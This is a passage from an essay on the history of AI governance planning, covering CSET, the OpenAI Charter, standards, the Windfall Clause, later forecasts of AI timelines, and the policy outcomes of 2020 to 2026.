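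One of CSET's fellows was working out specific changes to visa and green card procedures. Some would not need a vote in Congress, where immigration bills tend to become fights over the whole system. CSET also urged NIST, the federal standards institute, to develop a national test bed for AI products. An agency could act on advice like this within a year or two and reverse most of the changes later, so Flynn's objection to early recommendations largely does not apply.

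Toner doubted that anyone could carry out a grand AI strategy for the whole government. She saw more promise in people who understood the technology and could slightly adjust decisions that officials were going to make anyway. Her example was Robert Kennedy, who by one biographer's account influenced the Cuban Missile Crisis because he thought more about civilians than others in the room did. But nobody can plan to be present for such a decision, and she said most people who chose this kind of career would probably look back and feel they had not accomplished much.

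The centre's other main goal was training. Georgetown University said CSET aimed to prepare a generation of policymakers, analysts and diplomats. CSET hired research fellows early in their careers and hoped they would later take government jobs. Toner thought there was a shortage of people who understood machine learning and could also talk to an under-secretary of defence about the official's daily concerns.

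### Whether the expertise would transfer

People trained on the problems of 2019 might be badly prepared for transformative AI. Brundage had recommended near-term work in 2017 partly as training, and by 2019 he was more confident that such work would carry over. In the same interview as Clark, he called the distinction between short-term and long-term issues "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped to spread it. He argued that both would involve the same companies and governments, and perhaps the same measures, such as building links between AI laboratories or managing computing power. He thought the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

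Knowing how an agency makes decisions, and whom to call there, should stay useful for many years whatever happens in AI. Lessons about the technology can go out of date much faster. Toner's advice against export controls depended partly on the openness of AI research, which was already in question. OpenAI had recently withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, a decision Toner applauded for starting a debate. Matheny's emphasis on brittle systems would also be a poor guide to machines that were dangerous because they were competent. Experts who had built their reputations on either point might be slow to give it up.

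Wiblin questioned how much a centre like CSET could achieve if AI resembled electricity, as Toner thought, because a group studying electricity and security in the late nineteenth century might not have changed much. Toner replied that people could perhaps have thought harder about what electricity would make possible, such as much faster communication with troops in the field. CSET had not yet begun that sort of work on AI because it had concentrated on competition between the United States and China. This is a significant gap, because such work is the part of the centre's job most likely to help with transformative AI.

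80,000 Hours advises people choosing a present-day issue to ask where early choices are most likely to constrain how people later develop advanced AI. Visa rules, research funding and the government's approach to safety meet this test reasonably well, but much of the work that wins promotion in a large bureaucracy does not. 80,000 Hours concedes that people aiming for senior posts will probably spend most of their time on subjects unrelated to AI.

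### The influence of one funder

Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. It had also paid for outreach about Danzig's report, which it relied on to justify the CSET grant. Muehlhauser, Toner, Flynn and Dafoe all commented on the career guide or discussed it with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin told his listeners about the shared funder before he interviewed Toner. A graduate who wanted to know whether AI policy was important, how to enter it and where to work could have received all three answers from people connected to the same funder.

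The Hewlett Foundation became a second funder in November 2019. Its *Georgetown University* records a grant of $2 million over two years for work on AI and cybersecurity, or about $1 million a year, compared with an average of $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's money had more influence on who entered the field, and how large the field became, than on what CSET studied. With $11 million a year, CSET could hire many of the few people who understood both AI and security, and they then worked on the questions that interested its audience. Open Philanthropy had no obvious control over those questions. If it had dictated them, CSET would presumably have spent more time on advanced AI and less on comparing the United States with China.

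That audience was the national security establishment, whose concern with superiority had worried Open Philanthropy. The first stream of research measured which country was ahead, and officials who want to win a race can use such measurements whatever the researchers intended. Toner did argue that talk of an AI arms race was premature, and the third stream dealt with accidents. By working on the questions officials were already asking, CSET made its advice more likely to be heard, but it also risked encouraging the arms race that Brundage had warned about in 2017.

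## Proposals tied to events instead of dates: the OpenAI Charter, technical standards and the Windfall Clause

Training people for decisions that could come in any year takes a long time, and some of them won't be ready. Another option is to make a commitment now that takes effect when a particular event, called its trigger condition, occurs. For example, an insurer agrees to pay for fire damage without knowing when there will be a fire. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, and GovAI researchers proposed another in 2020. Between the two, GovAI's Peter Cihon suggested work on technical standards, which needs no trigger because it should be useful whenever advanced AI arrives.

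### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. It wrote that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain" but that the principles would guide it throughout AGI's development. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with no time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

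The promise required almost nothing of OpenAI in 2018, and OpenAI could make it without deciding whether AGI was ten or eighty years away. If OpenAI kept it, the leading developer would have one fewer rival and perhaps more time for safety work.

But the suggested trigger is itself a forecast, because people can only estimate whether the chance is above 50%. Even over a few years, good forecasters can miss a breakthrough, as superforecasters did in 2022 when predicting AI's progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who misjudged AGI as badly could think it very unlikely until it was built, and so never put the chance above 50%.

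The Charter also doesn't specify who decides when the condition holds. Presumably OpenAI would, although it would be giving up its own business and would know little about a rival's unreleased systems. It could also reject almost any rival as insufficiently "value-aligned". A reckless project, which would make a race most dangerous, does not qualify for help. And if OpenAI gave a careful rival a 60% chance of success within two years and itself a 55% chance, the rival would meet the suggested condition, but OpenAI could reasonably reply that the two were level.

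OpenAI's contract with Microsoft raised a similar problem, because some of its terms would change once OpenAI had built AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that this had happened. In February 2026 they announced that the definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged, but in April they largely dropped the AGI condition. Willison (2026) quotes the new terms, under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. With billions of dollars at stake, both companies evidently preferred a fixed date to an event they might disagree about.

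### What OpenAI did about the clause

In late 2022, OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to hurry their own, according to HotNews.ro's *Război total*, which retells a Reuters investigation. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. This did not break the Charter's promise, since few people would have given Anthropic an even chance of building AGI by the end of 2024. A few months later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited that promise as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

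In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the Charter part of their conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". According to Delaware News (2025), the company must use those principles. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics' group Not For Private Gain, points out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

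The restructuring did produce a possible judge, the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, even at shareholders' expense. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear whether dropping out of a race would count as such a question.

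In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*, and they do not include the promise to stop and assist. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, because companies can collaborate on safety while still competing. In its public policy agenda in June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guide its work. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. A month later, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

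By then the leading companies were discussing a joint slowdown. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman said he wanted the industry to put competition aside to deal with safety risks. Days later, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). None of the three offered to stop competing and help another.

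Any such offer would now carry a legal risk that OpenAI did not mention in 2018. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Lawyers in a similar case would presumably also use a written promise to "stop competing" with a rival, so a company that meant to keep such a promise would need advice on competition law well before the event that triggers it.

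### A trigger that was met

Another of OpenAI's event-based commitments has already been tested. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, provides for stopping further development when a model reaches "critical" capability in fields such as cyber operations. OpenAI had intended to specify the safeguards for such models before one appeared, but it still hadn't done so in the summer of 2026, when it found that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capability. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation, announced new safeguards, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

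So a voluntary trigger made a company pause, though OpenAI had to improvise much of the response. The Charter has the same weakness, because OpenAI left the details of assisting a rival for later. If the trigger gives two years' warning, the companies could spend much of that time negotiating who gets access to what.

According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that companies be required to show they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed successive capability thresholds. OpenAI favoured basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. An auditor can calculate perplexity on an agreed set of texts, so this condition is clearly easier to measure than a rival's chance of success. Someone would still have to judge whether a company's safeguards are "sufficient" and which threshold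 corresponds to real danger.

### Standards

Dafoe had thought an international agency for safety standards was almost certainly worth pursuing. In *Standards for AI Governance* (April 2019), Cihon argued that existing organisations could do much of that agency's work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEEE, an engineers' association, had long experience of getting experts from rival companies and countries to agree on technical standards, which are specifications for a product or a way of working. Cihon pointed out that international standards had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries.

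Standards are voluntary in principle, but a large customer may refuse to buy from a supplier that isn't certified as meeting them, and a government may write them into law. World trade rules also encourage governments to base their regulations on international standards.

Cihon's proposal suited an unknown arrival date because the committees, inspectors and working relationships would outlast the first standards. An inspector who learned to check a company's safety tests in 2022 could check those of a far more capable system in 2042. He made four main recommendations:

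- Leading AI laboratories should develop the capacity to take part in standardisation.
- AI researchers should join the work already under way at ISO and the IEEE.
- Researchers should study which standards were needed and how they could spread.
- Developers should use standards to encourage a culture of safety and responsibility.

A laboratory could have acted on the technical standards proposal within weeks by sending someone to a committee. It also had reason to hurry, because ISO was mostly concerned with making markets work better and the IEEE with ethics, and the laboratories most worried about advanced AI were largely absent from both. Flynn's fear of hard-to-reverse mistakes applies only partly to standards. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but a company that has paid for certification has an interest in keeping the old rules.

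ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and keep records. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. These practices are close to the culture of responsibility that Cihon wanted, but certification does not establish that any particular model is safe.

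More demanding standards have been slow to arrive. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems apply some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the system. In March 2026 the member states and the European Parliament both backed fixed dates instead. Companies can prepare more easily when they know the starting date, and waiting for standards rewards anyone who can delay them.

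The delays support Cihon's case for starting early, but they also show that standards depend on the arrival date in one respect. If experts need three years or more to specify how to test today's systems, people who expect transformative AI in five years can't count on standards written specifically for it.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract under which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if those profits become enormous. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry credits the idea to Bostrom and lists a talk on it by Cullen O'Keefe from June 2019. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the details in *The Windfall Clause*, published the following January. Flynn and Dafoe were co-authors, and the proposal turned Flynn's "common good principle" of 2017 into terms a company could sign. OpenAI helped pay for the work, and O'Keefe had an OpenAI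 address by the time the report came out.

O'Keefe and colleagues, like Dafoe in his agenda, wanted people to agree on sharing wealth before anyone knew who would be rich, while economic circumstances were "calm". They thought windfall profits unlikely but not implausible, and designed the contract to cost little if the profits never came.

Under the Windfall Clause, the amount a company owes depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of world output. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their schedule of rates as an illustration. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion, with both figures in 2010 dollars.

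| Profit as a share of world output | Share to give away | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would pay $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached the 20% band. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing.

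Because the bands grow with the world economy, the schedule works without a forecast of growth. If AI had raised world output to $600 trillion, the same $5 trillion would be 0.83% of it, and the company would owe $44 billion. Scaling the bands this way is sensible if the aim is to tax unusual dominance, but it makes the payment depend heavily on how many companies share the profits. A single company earning 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies earning 0.9% each would owe 0.08% in total, a twentieth as much, though AI would have enriched shareholders by the same amount.

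### Objections to the clause

A company that earned trillions of dollars might refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that courts are more likely to enforce clear terms, and that a company that had made small payments for years under the 1% band would find it hard to argue later that it had never meant to be bound. The organisation receiving the money would also be a party to the contract. These are good answers if the company still obeys the courts, but they are less reassuring if AI has made it powerful enough to ignore court rulings, which is one of the situations that worried Dafoe.

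The trigger could also be ambiguous. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed taking the profit figure from the company's accounts and the figure for world output from a designated body such as the World Bank, which they thought would keep the risk of costly disputes quite low. They admitted that evasion was a harder problem. A company might move profits to a subsidiary, so they suggested consolidated accounts and a term binding all affiliates. It might also hold its profits down by spending more than it needed to, so they proposed making the total payment rise smoothly with profits and letting the company keep at least half of every extra dollar.

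The Windfall Clause's profit condition is far clearer than the Charter's "better-than-even chance" of AGI, but a company may build powerful AI long before it makes large profits. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Neither company would have owed anything under the clause, however capable its models were.

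O'Keefe and colleagues expected a company that signed the Windfall Clause to gain goodwill, be less likely to face hostile regulation or expropriation, and recruit more easily. They cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also argued that American company law permits directors to sign, because the expected cost is low.

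That last argument is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that signing would be a convincing and costly signal of good intentions. If the promise is cheap enough for shareholders to accept, it reveals little about the company's motives. It also stays cheap only while the windfall is unlikely and far away. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that in 2020 a company saw a 1% chance of owing the $488 billion in 2060. Discounted at 5% a year, the expected cost of the promise would be about $0.7 billion. If the company waited until 2055, when the chance had risen to 50%, the expected cost would be about $191 billion. The contract can take effect in any year, but a company has to be persuaded to sign it while the windfall still looks remote.

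No leading AI company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. The closest parallel is OpenAI's limit on investors' returns, set when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, and profits above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. Like the Windfall Clause, the caps cost investors nothing unless the company became extraordinarily profitable.

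Investors accepted caps on their returns while OpenAI was small. In late 2024, new investors provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure without caps, and the restructuring of October 2025 removed the original caps. Dafoe was right that such promises are easier to obtain early, but this one was dropped before it was needed. In exchange for the caps, the nonprofit received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain estimated that the nonprofit's earlier stake was about 2%, plus all returns above the caps. The change probably leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, and worse off if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall that O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their clause to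 cover.

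## What became of the expertise and the advice, 2020 to 2026

Governments began asking for advice on advanced AI in earnest in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This was five and a half years after Flynn told most people to build up their skills and wait, and four years after Open Philanthropy funded CSET. Transformative AI had still not arrived, so the plans of 2017 to 2019 were first seriously tested before the event they were meant to prepare for.

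### Later estimates of the date

Grace's team repeated the 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. The table gives the year by which the respondents, taken together, thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
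| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first estimate hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys probably explains much of the change. Anyone using the survey to decide how long to study would have seen no reason to hurry until after governments had started asking for help. The answers about tasks and jobs were still as inconsistent as in 2016.

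In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a different milestone: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, they expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it by 2047.

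People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s, but this is a rough guide because the answers are medians from separate questions. In 2018, Dafoe was quoting about a 25% chance within twenty years, or by 2038. The two estimates are for different milestones but are similar, and the end of the 2030s is now only thirteen years away.

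The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. This question is closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI than any question about human-level machines, and the combined 35% by 2040 is far above the 10% by 2036 that had persuaded Karnofsky to fund the field. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that the 10% felt very bold in 2016. They now regard some of the funder's early views as accurate or even conservative.

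### What the systems could do by late 2026

METR measures models' present ability by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 110 days (3.6 months). The time horizon of public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If it kept doubling every 110 days, the horizon would grow a hundredfold during a two-year master's degree.

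A horizon of 27 hours on software tasks still doesn't give a date for transformative AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI tests the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The institute's milestone covers every desk job, so AI would have to do this kind of work well too.

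The people most worried about AI have changed their forecasts of its arrival the most. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now thinks "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", by which he means a period in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Most people in the same circles expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months; many would once have said a decade. They are still the small, closely connected group they were in 2017.

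Their newest evidence is a METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. Four researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was advancing very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the figure. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the danger very seriously, called for much more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

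Individual forecasters have also changed direction. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), the forecasters it follows brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, and almost all who revised them in 2025 pushed them back. Everyone who revised an estimate between January and April 2026 brought it forward again.

### Dafoe on what research is for

In September 2020, Dafoe reconsidered how research could help if nobody knew what the world would look like when the research was needed. *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* describes researchers first building up assets, which a chief executive, general, head of state or other leader later draws on to make an important decision. These assets include written answers, advisers who understand the problem, the standing those advisers need to be heard, and a shared view of the risks among the people who have to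 agree.

Dafoe called the usual view of research the "product model", in which funders pay for written answers to specific questions. That model suits work such as developing a vaccine, where everyone knows what the result should do. He preferred a "field-building model", and guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the written result. A researcher who writes a paper on arms control also learns the subject, meets the specialists, gains a reputation, and may train a younger colleague.

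Dafoe thought that a field might grow best if its members concentrated on doing good research. Similarly, governments award grants for basic research on scientific merit, even though they justify the spending partly by the skilled people and new firms it produces.

His main example was the international control of AI. He predicted that any attempt to plan it many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", because the details would depend on which governments were strong, what they feared and how the technology worked. But he thought people who had tried to write a plan would produce a good one faster when it was needed. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped Leo Szilard see the need for global control. When governments negotiated in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things no one could have foreseen in 1913, including espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the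 personalities of a few officials. The most serious American proposal needed the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, argued for it badly.

Dafoe's advice on priorities depended on how someone expected AI to develop. Someone who expects a single superintelligent system to emerge from rapid self-improvement "beginning sometime soon" should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy as electricity did, or to consist of many specialised services, should study a much wider range of institutions. Dafoe gave weight to each of these views and wanted a broad portfolio. He compared the field he hoped for to a metropolis linked to many other disciplines, rather than an island.

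The essay makes a better case for capacity-building than the career guides did. Flynn wanted people in position to carry out a strategy once researchers had found one. Dafoe no longer expected a strategy to be finished in advance, so the people he wanted trained would have to write one under pressure.

The 80% figure is only a guess, and it came from someone who ran a field-building centre. Failure is also hard to detect when a centre's main product is competence, because, although readers can judge a paper, the centre can claim success for years until somebody needs that competence. Events in 2023 provided a partial check.

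### The funder's reasons

In the same year, Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was difficult to find any policy goal that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics less bitter, or it might leave too little time for safety work.

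He called this sign uncertainty, because the effect could be positive or negative, and showed in a footnote what it costs. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. A second grant has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Their expected values are

$$0.4\times100=40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4\times100-0.2\times100=20$$

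The second grant costs $50,000 for each unit of benefit, twice as much as the first. Muehlhauser encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research. His calculation applies Flynn's argument about harmful recommendations to grantmaking. Neither includes an arrival date, and a better forecast of that date would not have shown him whether regulation helped.

Open Philanthropy mostly paid for research, training and advice on nearer problems, and for a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods of testing whether advanced AI can be trusted. Muehlhauser lists 37 grants connected with governance since 2015. By his rough classification, 22 went almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those date from 2020. Measured by number of grants, much of the field was less than three years old when ChatGPT came out, although this measure counts CSET's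 $55 million as a single grant.

Muehlhauser's model of success was the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, two foundations paid for a group of experts, who warned in a report that its nuclear weapons might go astray. The experts briefed two senators, who built a consensus within three or four weeks, and one of them stayed behind to help draft the bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered the case only to show how much technology policy can achieve, but it is also good evidence about timing. Without having predicted the Soviet collapse years ahead, the foundations found people who already understood nuclear weapons and paid them to write the advice when it was needed, much as Dafoe recommended.

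In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) still had no list of policy goals to offer. He thought a shortage of strategic clarity was a large part of what was holding the field back, as Flynn had in 2017.

Flynn no longer endorses his 2017 essay, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, and has given no reason on its page. He may have changed his mind about waiting or about who could do the research, or he may have thought the advice was out of date. About three years after publication, a reader asked whether the questions had become clearer and whether there were more jobs, but nobody answered.

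Berger and Oehlsen sound more satisfied in their later account. They say that in the early years there were few obvious ways to improve outcomes, so the funder supported institutions and people, including many who disagreed with each other. But they also describe a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" that remained after a decade of this work. The programme may have trained too few people, but it seems more likely that demand grew faster than anyone could train them. We can't be sure which from a funder's review of its own grants.

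### Where the people went

GovAI left Oxford and its parent, the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2021 and became a separate non-profit. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. By then most of the people who had written the early plans were working elsewhere.

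| Person | Part in the early plans | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Wrote the Oxford agenda, founded GovAI | Joined DeepMind in 2021 |
| Miles Brundage | Wrote the 80,000 Hours guide | Led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits |
| Jade Leung | Commented on Flynn's essay, worked at GovAI | OpenAI, then chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute |
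| Jason Matheny | Founded CSET | White House in 2021, president of RAND from 2022 |
| Helen Toner | Directed strategy at CSET | Also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 |
| Carrick Flynn | Advised people to gain influence and wait | Ran for Congress in 2022 |

Efforts to gain influential positions had uncertain results. Flynn lost the Democratic primary in Oregon even though a political committee financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. Toner did reach a powerful position and was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within five days and she left the board.

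The moves into companies are harder to assess. Someone inside DeepMind or OpenAI can influence a release that an outside adviser would hear about only afterwards. 80,000 Hours had come to rank such jobs first. But employees have to consider the company's interests, so a government that wants independent advice can't get it from them.

The organisations survived the departures, and Open Philanthropy kept funding several of them. Its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records $2.5 million for GovAI and $358,850 for the Forecasting Research Institute to define and forecast "tripwire" tests of dangerous abilities. These tests resemble the forecasting targets that Dafoe requested in 2018.

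### Washington

CSET's people were the first to take government posts. When President Biden took office in January 2021, several moved into the White House and the National Security Council, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, an expert on the computer chip supply chain. Khan and his colleagues at CSET had already recommended controls on the equipment that China needed to make advanced chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of both that equipment and the most powerful AI chips.

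The controls on China's access to chips are the clearest case of expertise and a proposal arriving together, and they came before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy might have had mixed feelings about them, since they were largely an attempt to preserve the technological superiority that it thought officials cared about too much. How much CSET contributed is uncertain, because the previous administration had already begun restricting access and many officials wanted to go further.

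A year later Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI and helped produce President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of red-team tests. Red-team testing was the practice that the *Malicious Use* report had recommended most concretely in 2018. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute, where Paul Christiano became head of safety in 2024.

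In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows drew attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Some also argued that the licensing rules popular in these circles would protect the leading AI companies, to which Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties. Horizon and Open Philanthropy answered that Horizon operated independently and existed to supply technical knowledge, not to promote particular policies. In December Politico reported that RAND, under Matheny, had helped with the executive order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

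The reply is reasonable, though incomplete. A fellow in a senator's office works for the senator, and Congress was short of people who understood machine learning. But Dafoe's own account lists a shared perception of risks among the things that field-building produces, and a funder can shape policy without giving instructions if it chooses which kind of expert to train. The arrangement also continued. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND another $6 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he assigned it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

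President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Flynn had feared that early policies would be too hard to undo, but this one was easy to revoke. The chip controls had support in both parties, which may be why they survived the change of president, though in a weaker form.

### London and Brussels

The British government moved fastest. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, and by November it had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and held an international summit at Bletchley Park. Leung joined the institute as it grew. It badly needed the kind of policy research she had found missing from Flynn's scheme in 2017.

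GovAI supplied some of the advice. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and 23 others, including Leung, Brundage, Avin and O'Keefe, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. It proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require companies to register and report on them, and give a regulator the power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. People who had spent years on related questions had no such plan ready in 2018, but wrote this one when officials wanted it, as Dafoe had predicted they would.

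The institute could hire experts quickly, but when it opened it had no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depended on agreements with the developers.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when the career guides still advised most people to work in Washington. The draft regulated AI by its use, for example in hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, among others, urged legislators to include them, and member states began to do so in 2022. After ChatGPT was released, how to regulate these models became one of the hardest questions in the negotiations. The final text, agreed in December 2023, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and requires its developer to test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

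That left the practical details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management. A few trained people could evidently matter a good deal at this stage, though hardly any had been available for the first draft.

### Which proposals were ready

In April 2023, Muehlhauser finally produced a list, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. He recalled his earlier doubt that anyone could identify useful goals, and wrote that much had changed since. The ideas still needed a great deal of work before a legislator could use them. The table shows what became of five of them.

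| Muehlhauser's idea | What followed |
|---|---|
| A licence to develop the most advanced models | Congress had passed no such requirement by late 2026 |
| Compulsory testing and evaluation | Reporting of test results under the 2023 order, until 2025; testing under the EU's act |
| Information security requirements | Included in the EU's act for the most capable models |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Included in the EU's act and in California's SB 53, signed in 2025 |
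| A narrow exemption from competition law for safety cooperation | None in force when consumers sued four AI companies in September 2026 |

The list appeared five months after ChatGPT, too late to count as ready in advance but in time for the executive order six months later and for everything that followed in Europe and the American states. Most of the delay came afterwards, in legislatures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 before signing SB 53, a less strict bill that Berger and Oehlsen name among the proposals they find valuable. By January 2026 there was enough law for METR to publish a guide for laboratory staff covering SB 53, the EU's code, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

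Independent checking was still weak. METR's researchers could examine Anthropic in 2026 because the company allowed it, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Mother Jones reports that the company has promised six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and contrasts this with the stricter independence of bank examiners. There were now inspectors who knew what to look for, which would not have been true in 2018, but no law gave them a right of access.

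### Whether earlier advice would have helped

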